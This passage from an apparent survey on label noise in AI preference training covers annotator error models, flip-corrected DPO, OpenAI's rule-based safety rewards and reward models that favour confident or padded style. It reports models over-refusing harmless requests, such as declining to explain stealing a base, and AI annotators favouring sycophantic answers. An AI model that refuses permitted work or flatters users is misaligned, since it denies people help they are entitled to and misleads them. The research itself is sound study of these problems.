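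Dawid and Skene's method does no better in this situation. If three annotators share every error, their labels always match, and the best-fitting estimate is that all three are perfect and 62.5% of the answers are unsafe. Adding a fourth annotator who follows the policy exactly would not help. The fitted matrices would show this person as the least accurate of the four, missing 24% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagging 7% of the safe ones.

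Something similar could happen with the DICES conversations, where the majority of annotators accepted many answers that the experts called unsafe. A model fitted only to the annotators' labels would probably have matched the majority, and an expert whose labels were added to theirs would have looked overcautious.

Labels alone do not determine which category is which. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in the true categories and in the rows of every matrix leaves the observed labels equally probable. Pullin and colleagues use imaginary ratings to rule out the swapped solution, on the assumption that annotators are usually right. This assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but it is not derived from the labels.

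Annotators can also err on the same items because those items are difficult, even if they all understand the policy. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, therefore add terms to the model for how difficult each item is and how easy it is to guess. They call the inferred categories "consensus categories", which is more accurate than "true categories" because a consensus can still differ from the developer's policy.

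The solution is to get evidence from outside the pool of annotators. Many developers use reference items, for which they have a trusted label, ideally from the people who wrote the policy. On 100 safe reference answers, the strict annotator would flag about 30, give or take nine, while a careful annotator would flag about five, so the two are easy to tell apart. However, the reference items must include harmless mentions of weapons, or the strict annotator will get a perfect score.

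*VGGSounder* (2025), a test of whether AI models recognise what can be seen and heard in video clips, used reference items in two ways. It fixed the true labels of those items while running Dawid and Skene's algorithm on the rest, and it used each annotator's errors on the reference items to fill in a starting matrix. Each reference item had five independent annotations. That is probably enough for questions of fact, such as whether a dog is barking, but five people who misread a safety policy in the same way would produce a wrong reference label. Han and colleagues warn that supposed gold standards are often biased and almost always noisy.

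Reference labels matter even more when there are few annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two AI annotators to classify comments in computer code. Even with two categories, two annotators' labels give three independent frequencies, while the model has five unknowns (one for how common the categories are and two for each annotator). Many sets of error rates therefore fit the labels equally well. The researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting values and favoured matrices in which the annotators were accurate, so their results depend heavily on those choices.

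### When preference labels flip

In a preference pair, it is usually arbitrary which answer comes first. The simplest confusion matrix for such labels has only one error rate, the probability $e$ that the recorded choice is the reverse of the true one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the training loss for a known flip rate. They developed the correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it also applies to training a reward model:

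$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label}) - e\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, let $a$ be the loss for the true label and $b$ the loss for its opposite. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-e$ and reversed with probability $e$, so the average corrected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\frac{(1-e)a - eb}{1-2e} \;+\; e\,\frac{(1-e)b - ea}{1-2e} \;=\; \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,a \;=\; a$$

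The terms containing $b$ cancel, and what remains is the loss that clean labels would have given.

In the earlier example, a flip rate of 20% turned a true preference of 80% into 68%. Ordinary training reproduces the 68%, and the corrected loss restores the 80%. Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the loss for the opposite label, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it. On the same data, label smoothing would give 61%, which is further from the truth, although it discourages a model from fitting individual wrong labels too closely.

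Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a policy trained with this correction. The bound is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping it constant takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40%. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's preference data, they flipped some of the labels and found that the corrected loss outperformed both ordinary DPO and label smoothing.

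Those experiments suit the method because the flips were random. A theorem in *ROPO* (2024) confirms that random flips at rates below one half shrink the better answer's lead but don't reverse it. When flips depend on the answers' features, the better answer can fall behind.

Take a group of pairs in which answer A sounds assured and answer B is plain but accurate. Annotators who applied the developer's criteria would choose B 70% of the time. Suppose that an assured tone changes 40% of the choices that should have gone to B and none of those that should have gone to A. A's share of the labels then rises from 30% to $0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.70 = 58\%$. Overall, 28% of the labels are wrong. If the developer knows this figure exactly and applies the correction, the estimated preference for A becomes

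$$\frac{0.58 - 0.28}{1 - 2 \times 0.28} = 68\%$$

The corrected figure is further from the true 30% than the uncorrected one. The correction assumes that errors weakened A's lead, but they created it. Even on pairs with no difference in tone and no errors, the correction would inflate a true 70% preference to 95%.

A confusion matrix with a separate error rate for each direction solves the problem and gives $(0.58 - 0.40)/(1 - 0.40) = 30\%$. To use it, the developer must know which answer sounds more assured and how often tone changes a choice. The developer can estimate that frequency from reference pairs, but only if someone already suspects that tone affects choices.

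Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, testing which rate works best on held-out data. If the same annotators labelled the held-out pairs, those labels contain the same bias toward an assured tone, so the test cannot detect it.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. A pair with a probability of 50% has no influence on training. Above 50%, the training step can reverse direction and favour the answer that the annotator rejected, depending on how confident the policy is. This allows for errors that vary between pairs, but a mistaken estimate can reverse a correct label.

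### Reward models with a term for each annotator

Some recent work estimates rewards and annotators' reliability together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add one number to the Bradley-Terry model for each annotator $s$:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\lambda_s\,(r(A) - r(B))\big), \qquad -1 \le \lambda_s \le 1$$

When A's reward is one unit higher than B's, an annotator with $\lambda_s = 1$ chooses A 73% of the time. An annotator with $\lambda_s = 0$ chooses at random, like someone clicking through the task to get paid. At $\lambda_s = -1$, the annotator chooses A 27% of the time.

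Shejole and colleagues also use an EM algorithm. It first uses the current rewards to estimate each annotator's $\lambda_s$, which is high if their choices tend to follow the reward gaps and negative if they tend to oppose them. It then recalculates the rewards with these values as weights, so choices by an annotator with a $\lambda_s of zero are ignored, and choices by an annotator with a negative $\lambda_s$ count in favour of the rejected item. Unlike Crowd-BT, an earlier model of this kind, the method does not need reference items to set the starting values. They report that it outperforms existing methods on real and synthetic data, especially when many annotators answer at random or adversarially.

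Without reference items, the method still doesn't correct errors that annotators share. Reversing the sign of every reward and every $\lambda_s$ gives the same probabilities, an ambiguity that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also mentions. If most annotators favour responses with a confident tone, those responses will get higher rewards, and an annotator who checks the facts may get a low or negative weight. The method would then discard or reverse the most useful labels.

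A single number also describes an annotator much more crudely than a confusion matrix does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, objects that single-number models keep an annotator's reliability fixed across all contexts. An annotator who follows the policy closely on drugs but flags every mention of a weapon would receive one middling score.

Shejole and colleagues review two models that describe the bias itself. In FactorBT, an annotator sometimes judges the items on their merits and sometimes responds to an irrelevant feature, such as an item's position on the screen. In BARP, each annotator adds a personal bonus or penalty to every item in a certain group. In the earlier example, the group would be answers with an assured tone, and the bonus would be the shared liking worth 0.2 units of reward. BARP can estimate how much more one annotator likes assured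 answers than another does, but not a liking common to everyone from the choices alone, because raising every annotator's bonus by 0.2 and lowering the reward of every assured answer by 0.2 leaves the probability of every choice unchanged.

Shejole and colleagues' method scores a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model for a chatbot has to score answers that nobody has compared. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts its output for each annotator. People use a scale from 0 to 100 differently: some give high scores to almost everything, and some rarely leave the middle. Raj predicts annotator $j$'s score for an answer as

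$$\text{score} = a_j \times r + b_j$$

where $b_j$ reflects how generous the annotator is and $a_j$ how strongly their scores respond to a change in reward. An annotator with few ratings gives unreliable estimates, so Raj moves them towards the population average. The weight on the annotator's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + V)$, where $\tau^2$ measures how much annotators really differ and $V$ how uncertain this annotator's estimate is. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the annotator's estimate and the average.

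Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset that identifies which annotator gave each score. The method reduced the root-mean-square prediction error to 23.3 points, 8.6% below the 25.5 points obtained with one adjustment for everybody. Most of the gain came from fitting each person separately, which reduced the error to 23.7 without moving estimates towards the average. On a dataset of harm ratings, the full method reduced the error by 9.7%. The method was less dependable with other underlying models, and it increased the error on two of three Llama-type models trained to predict coherence scores.

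Much of the improvement has little to do with what annotators value. When Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers, the gain from estimating each person's generosity remained, and it was larger than the gain that depended on real rewards. Demographics could not replace the individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a detectable effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in generosity.

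The adjustment also doesn't change the ranking of answers. As long as $a_j$ is positive, the answer with the higher reward still has the higher predicted score, and accuracy on preference pairs was 68.3% with or without individual adjustments. An annotator who mistakes confidence for accuracy will therefore still prefer the confident answer in Raj's model. The adjustment does change the size of the reward gaps, which can matter because policy training responds to size as well as order. In a test Raj preregistered, training on the unadjusted reward collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of 1.0 from its starting point, while training on the adjusted reward did not.

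## OpenAI's safety labels and the change to written rules

In November 2024, researchers at OpenAI described a method that needs far fewer safety labels, whereas statistical corrections start from labels that annotators have already given. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which annotators ranked answers to users who had brought up self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

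Mu and colleagues blame underspecified instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own judgement. Many people probably expect a caring answer to include a hotline number. The resulting labels can make a model overcautious or judgemental towards users, and correcting them often means paying for new ones. The paper does not report how many annotators favoured the hotline or whether their preference reached a finished model. A model that OpenAI had trained without any safety labels also gave a US hotline number in a sample answer, so safety annotators are not the only possible source of this behaviour.

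### From a written policy to a reward

The method, called Rule-Based Rewards, starts from two documents. A content policy sorts users' requests into categories, and a behaviour policy sets the type of response for each category. The simplified policies in the paper cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A request for malware calls for a "hard refusal", a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses a wish to die should get a "soft refusal", which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. The model should comply with harmless requests that touch on these subjects, such as one for a story in which the main character commits suicide.

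Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions than on a long policy with many layers. They therefore broke OpenAI's policies into 21 propositions rather than asking human or AI annotators for an overall rating. Each proposition is a true-or-false statement about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses language that is threatening". BeaverTails had similarly split harmlessness into yes/no questions for people.

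A language model called the grader reads the prompt, the answer and one proposition at a time, and replies "yes" or "no". The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature, a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1. Combinations of propositions also define five classes of answer, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and the probability of each class is a further feature. The total reward for answer $c$ to prompt $p$ is

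$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{RM}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons of helpfulness that included no unsafe requests. The weights $w_i$ determine how much each feature adds or subtracts. Human preferences still affect the reward, but the rules define what counts as a good refusal.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one answer with the forbidden content. The policy already fixes the order of the four, so no annotator has to rank them. For every pair, the fitting procedure reduces the loss

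$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. There are at most 23 features for any type of response, so the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category are enough.

### One refusal under the rules

OpenAI's example policy includes the request "give me a malware program in C++". The content policy classes this as a request for help with wrongdoing, and the behaviour policy calls for a hard refusal. The table compares three possible answers. The helpfulness scores are invented, and the rule scores are weights that Mu and colleagues set by hand and tested as an alternative to fitted weights.

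| Answer | What the grader finds | Class | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and declines | Apology, refusal, nothing else | Ideal | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Declines and calls the request reprehensible | Refusal, judgemental language | Unacceptable | 0.4 | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| Writes the malware | Disallowed content | Disallowed | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the malware first. Adding the rules puts the polite refusal first, but the malware still scores higher than the rude refusal, although the policy ranks the rude refusal higher. The loss for that pair is $1 + 0.5 - 0.07 = 1.43$, so the fitting procedure would keep adjusting the weights. With weights ten times as large, the totals become 10.2 for the polite refusal, −2.9 for the rude refusal and −8.5 for the malware, and every loss is zero. Mu and colleagues trained models with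 both sets of hand-set weights and found that these generally caused more unnecessary refusals than fitted weights.

Under the rules for self-harm, an ideal soft refusal encourages the user to seek professional help but does not provide resources such as web links. A US hotline number therefore counts against an answer, which removes the annotators' mistake. The correct number for the user's own country would presumably count against it too, even though that number might be useful.

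### How accurate the grader was

The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to check the grader and improve its prompts: 268 for requests the model should comply with, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. The method needed no other new human labels. The researchers then compared graders of four sizes.

| Grader | Average accuracy on the propositions |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
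| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

The large grader was comparable in size to GPT-4, while the smallest was trained with about 0.001% as much computing power and did worse than a coin toss. The method therefore became practical only once very capable models existed. Even the large grader was less reliable on judgements that take knowledge of the subject. It recognised a statement of inability to help 98% of the time, but correctly judged whether an answer was complete and accurate only 83% of the time. The graders' accuracy may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had adjusted the prompts by hand on the same 518 answers.

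### Was the comparison with human labels fair?

Mu and colleagues compared three policies: one trained only on helpfulness data, one trained also on safety labels from annotators, and one trained with the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Policy trained with | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
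|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a model needs to do well on both to score highly. The policy trained on human safety labels never produced disallowed content, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. In one sample it declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

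OpenAI's human labels had several advantages. The annotators knew the policies and had labelled similar prompts for months. They generated four answers to each prompt, rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and supplied an ideal answer. But the first model trained on their data refused every harmless request in the test set.

The selection of answers caused the problem. OpenAI had asked annotators to collect diverse answers but had not specified how often a harmless request should come with a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of harmless requests did, so refusals appeared in the reward model's training data as good answers three times as often as bad ones. Safety comparisons made up 1% of that data, but this was enough for the model to give refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers then replaced one of the weaker answers to every harmless request with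 a stock refusal and trained a second policy, the one in the table.

The comparison is therefore poor evidence about distorted labels. The reward model would have learned to favour refusals even if the annotators had rated every answer exactly as the policy required. The comparison does show an advantage of rules, because they penalise an unnecessary refusal whenever the model being trained produces one, even if nobody collected an example.

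The F1 scores also depend on the mix of prompts. The human evaluation had 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for a refusal, but the share of answers free of disallowed content covers both groups. For the policy trained with rules, 2.7% of answers contained disallowed content, which amounts to nine or ten answers. If these were all responses to the 70 unsafe requests, the policy failed on about one in seven of them. An F1 that measured safety only on those requests would be between 91 and 92, about the same as for the human labels. On OpenAI's internal test, which has a more even mix, the rules scored 94.4 and the human labels 91.1, but that test graded answers using the same propositions as in training.

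OpenAI's moderation model picked out 790 prompts as unsafe from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Llama Guard, an outside classifier, flagged 4.8% of the answers to these prompts from the policy trained with rules and 1.2% of those from the policy trained on human labels. The rules produced a model that refuses far fewer harmless requests but lets somewhat more unsafe content through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a developer weighs these two kinds of error, which F1 weighs equally.

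Adding the rules to a reward model that already favours refusals is a better test of them as a remedy. When Mu and colleagues did this, unnecessary refusals fell by 16% with the reward model trained on human safety labels and by 10% with one trained on outdated safety labels. In both cases the rules offset the bias without anyone relabelling the data.

### Relabelling old data by rule

Rules can also replace the labels in existing datasets. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, tried this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published preference data. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Most of these are irrelevant to any given pair. A rule about mental health, for example, says little about an answer on data privacy. A small model called the Rule Adapter therefore picks five rules for each pair, having learned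 to favour those with the highest values of

$$|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)| + \gamma \cdot \text{sim}(x, u_i)$$

$\psi_i$ is an answer's score under rule $i$, from 0 to 1. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how closely the rule $u_i$ relates to the prompt $x$. If two answers score 0.9 and 0.2 on privacy but both score 0.8 on politeness, the privacy rule is more useful. An AI annotator, Llama 3 70B, then scores both answers under the five rules, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred answer.

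Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, choosing the rules with the largest gaps yields labels that carry the most information about the true preference. But the gaps are calculated from the AI annotator's scores, so if the annotator misapplies a rule to one of the two answers, the error creates a gap and makes that rule more likely to be chosen.

They trained reward models on 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs with either the original labels or the new ones. On the safety section of RewardBench, models trained on the new labels scored 93.7, compared with 91.2 for the original labels. The new labels also shifted the models towards favouring refusals. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.1% on questions that a model should refuse to answer, but fell from 94.0% to 89.6% on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A list made up only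 of safety rules probably has few ways to reward an answer for being useful. OpenAI's rules avoided some of this problem by including a separate set for requests that the model should answer.

The choice of rules mattered more than having rules at all. In a separate test on synthetic data, labels based on five randomly chosen rules gave a safety score of 93.3, while labels from GPT-4 without any rules gave 93.4. Labels based on the rules the Rule Adapter selected gave 95.1.

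### Curation by people and AI together

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept human annotators but gave them AI-drafted notes to work from. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used 26 million of them, after curation, to train a series of reward models. In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of the data. The notes for each pair covered the type of task, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed and how to decide between the two answers. AI annotators labelled further pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for new pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong.

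Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions to find out which part of the human work mattered.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

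People who saw only the conversation and the two answers, as in much ordinary preference labelling, improved the reward model very little. Most of the gain came from clearer criteria and a way to check facts. This fits the hotline case, where annotators lacked an instruction, and the case of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who rewarded web links without following them.

AI annotators did worse without human examples. After eight rounds, reward models trained on data curated only by AI averaged about 74, compared with 83 for the full method. Liu and colleagues report that AI annotators with human examples matched trusted labels 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, while people working without AI tools matched them 81% and 76% of the time. That comparison favours the combined method, because the trusted labels came from people who had used AI tools under the same protocol.

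In the second stage, two reward models screened the remaining tens of millions of pairs and reversed some of the labels. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 92% of the reversals. All the pairs originally labelled by people were in the first stage, so the labels reversed in the second came from AI models or other automatic methods, and such labels evidently need correcting too. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of the data had brought almost no improvement.

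Liu and colleagues also noticed that when they mixed pairs expressing opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why. If half the labels favour brief answers and half favour detailed ones, the reward for detail settles near zero, and any other feature the winning answers happen to share, such as bullet points, has more influence on the score. Swapping half the labels had a similar effect in *Aligning to Illusions*. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by writing down in advance which preference applied to each pair. They call these findings "under-studied" and give no figures for them.

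Under the protocol, annotators follow a prepared guideline for every pair. This makes them more consistent, but the team acknowledges that it also gives them less room to express a minority preference. The team discarded any pair for which annotators could not tell which answer was better.

### Who exercises the judgement

Critics can object that rules only move the judgement from annotators to the people who write the rules and the models that apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines discretion as the latitude annotators have in applying principles. They have none when every principle favours the same answer, but they have to use it when principles conflict or when no principle favours either answer, as with the hotline. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites earlier findings that these two kinds of case make up a large part of alignment data, and that annotators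 disagree even where the principles are supposed to agree. The principles a developer enforces can therefore differ considerably from the ones it wrote down.

Mu and colleagues treat writing the policies as outside their scope and assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated. But somebody at OpenAI had to decide that an answer about self-harm should not provide resources. A rule like this affects every answer in its category, whereas an annotator's dislike of hotline numbers would affect only that annotator's labels. The grader's errors are also shared across its labels, so adding more labels will not average them out. Mu and colleagues warn that moving feedback from people to AI reduces human supervision and may magnify the models' biases.

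A defender of rules can reply that the judgement in a rule is at least visible and easy to revise. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, a developer can reduce conflict and silence by changing the principles or the pairs of answers. Mu and colleagues point out that correcting a grader's prompt affects all the data immediately, whereas correcting annotators' instructions may mean discarding labels and collecting new ones. They also criticise earlier AI feedback for relying on principles as broad as choosing the less harmful response, which leave the AI annotator to decide what is harmful; narrow propositions leave it much less to decide.

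The reply is convincing as far as the developer is concerned, but less so for outsiders, because OpenAI says the policies in the paper are simplified examples that do not reflect any real ones. The reply also does not extend easily to matters of taste. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for tasks such as judging an essay, and they suggest using rules for clear requirements and human preferences for the rest.

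### How far rules have replaced preference labels

OpenAI has used rule-based rewards in its products. Its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the rules as a way to make models safe "without extensive human data collection". According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, the company said the rewards had been part of its safety work since the launch of GPT-4.

By 2026, researchers were using a similar approach well beyond safety. They judged answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and often had an AI model write a new one for each prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. It cites reports that rubrics worked better than preference-trained reward models for instruction following, but adds that direct comparisons in expert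 fields are scarce because few datasets have the same experts giving both kinds of feedback on the same tasks.

Some systems need no new human labels once the rubric generator exists. *Rubricon* (2026) used AI-written rubrics as the reward for training a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions. That model scored higher on expert-written rubrics than one trained with another generator's rubrics. The experiment did not include a model trained on human preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an AI-written rubric and an AI annotator to label preference pairs. It keeps a pair only if the annotator picks the same answer when the order is reversed, which guards against bias toward the answer shown first.

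These are research systems, and they do not establish how many commercial developers have made the same change.

Written rubrics can also depend on human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question and rewards it when the rubric ranks two reports as people did. The trained model's rubrics separated accepted from rejected reports much more clearly. The researchers describe human preference as the primary signal and AI judgements of quality as secondary. Such a model can inherit its annotators' biases. If they favoured reports with an assured tone, it could learn to include confidence among the criteria.

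## Style rewarded in place of substance

People find fewer factual errors in a chatbot's answer when it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions. They used a hidden instruction to make the models respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, as if they did not know the subject. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

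| Tone | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the three tones in opposite orders by number of errors. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, but the crowdworkers marked the most errors in them. For assertive answers, the crowdworkers reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate. They also missed inconsistency with the user's request, finding it in 2.6% of assertive answers, compared with 19.3% for the researchers.

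The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between their 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. They also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures come from up to 300 answers per tone, but they would be right only if assertive answers contained far fewer errors than cautious ones, and the researchers found no sign of that.

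Hosking and colleagues also varied the complexity of the language, with less effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those full of technical terms. The researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively. Crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both kinds of answer, but technical wording did not make them miss more.

### What an overall score leaves out

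Most preference labels record only an overall judgement. To find out what goes into that judgement, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check 900 answers for ten kinds of error, while a second group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Harmful or ungrammatical answers were too rare for the regression to detect any effect.

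Refusals are also much easier to spot than factual errors. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers reached 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors. The small weight for factual errors covers only the errors that the first group marked. Crowdworkers miss most factual errors, and the ones nobody notices don't lower an answer's rating.

Splitting the judgement into separate questions, as Ji and colleagues did for safety, does not fully solve this. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers taken from a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less true, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have affected their other judgements. Separate questions may still change how people weigh the errors they notice, because crowdworkers who checked for errors first gave overall scores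 that followed those errors more closely.

Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The form also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people are likely to call a good answer persuasive. Hosking and colleagues add that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. The evidence is weak because the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

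### Changing one feature at a time

Style and substance are hard to separate in ordinary answers, because longer answers usually contain more information and people who use technical terms often know the subject. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, and 39% of preferred answers contained a list, compared with 32% of rejected ones. GPT-4, used as an AI annotator, generally showed stronger preferences of this kind. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, that GPT-4 favours longer answers more than people do. Figures like these cannot show whether people prefer length itself or the information that tends to come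 with it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated style from substance. They studied five features: length, structure (formatting as a list), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature and change nothing else. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting introduces other changes too, so they then had GPT-4o rewrite the exaggerated answer to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. These form a counterfactual pair, two answers that should differ only in that feature.

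Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Paid workers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions required specialist knowledge. Four reward models, all trained on an earlier version of the Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the exaggerated answer wins. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority choose different answers:

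$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{\text{pairs where model and human majority disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The reward models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of the length pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. People seem to dislike extra words that add nothing, even though they tend to vote for longer answers on Chatbot Arena. Reward models and people agreed most on structure, where the models chose the list 89.5% of the time and people about as often. The structure result may be unreliable, because the paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, both answers in those pairs may have been lists.

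People chose the sycophantic answer in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. AI annotators such as GPT-4o chose it much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

Miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with the human majority, averaged 39.4% across the five features. For jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance.

The human majority is an unreliable standard, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues drop ties, then give a pair an agreement score of 1 if all three people agreed and 2/3 if two outvoted one. The average score for length was 71.9%, so the vote was unanimous on only about one pair in six. Three other people might often have chosen the other answer, if only because some readers want more detail than others. Some of the measured disagreement is therefore noise in the human votes.

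### How a reward model exaggerates a cue

On average, the five features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models' choices fairly strongly favored features that people mildly disliked.

A reward model can learn to reward style even when annotators make no mistakes. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate answer, and when only one answer in a training pair uses jargon, that answer is more accurate 60% of the time. Annotators then choose the answer with jargon in 60% of these pairs, though they don't care about jargon. A reward model that can spot jargon but can't check facts learns to score answers with jargon $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher, even when they aren't more accurate.

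The reward models' training data fit this account in the case of jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs, whose labels they treat as human judgements. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, far more often than in the counterfactual pairs. Policy training can turn a lead this small into a large difference in behaviour, as with the 55% share in the earlier example. Answers formatted as lists won 65.5% of the time when the other answer had no list.

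The account works less well for length and vagueness, because in the training sample these features had about the same correlation with the labels as with people's choices between the rewritten answers. The labels alone don't explain why the reward models favoured longer, vaguer answers. Padded rewrites by GPT-4o are probably unlike most of the training answers, and a reward model's scores for unfamiliar text may reflect associations that nobody has identified.

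The gap between models and people may have other causes. The people who judged the counterfactual pairs were not the ones who had labelled the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature is easier to notice when it is the only difference between two answers. An annotator might not consciously notice jargon when reading two ordinary answers, but would see it at once if nothing else differed.

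These results matter for the idea of an applied taxonomy because they show that a reward model can apply categories its annotators did not. A developer who checks only the labels could find nothing wrong and still get a reward model that favours padding. To find the fault, the developer needs pairs in which the response with the more appealing style does not have the better content, and these are rare in ordinary preference data.

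### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

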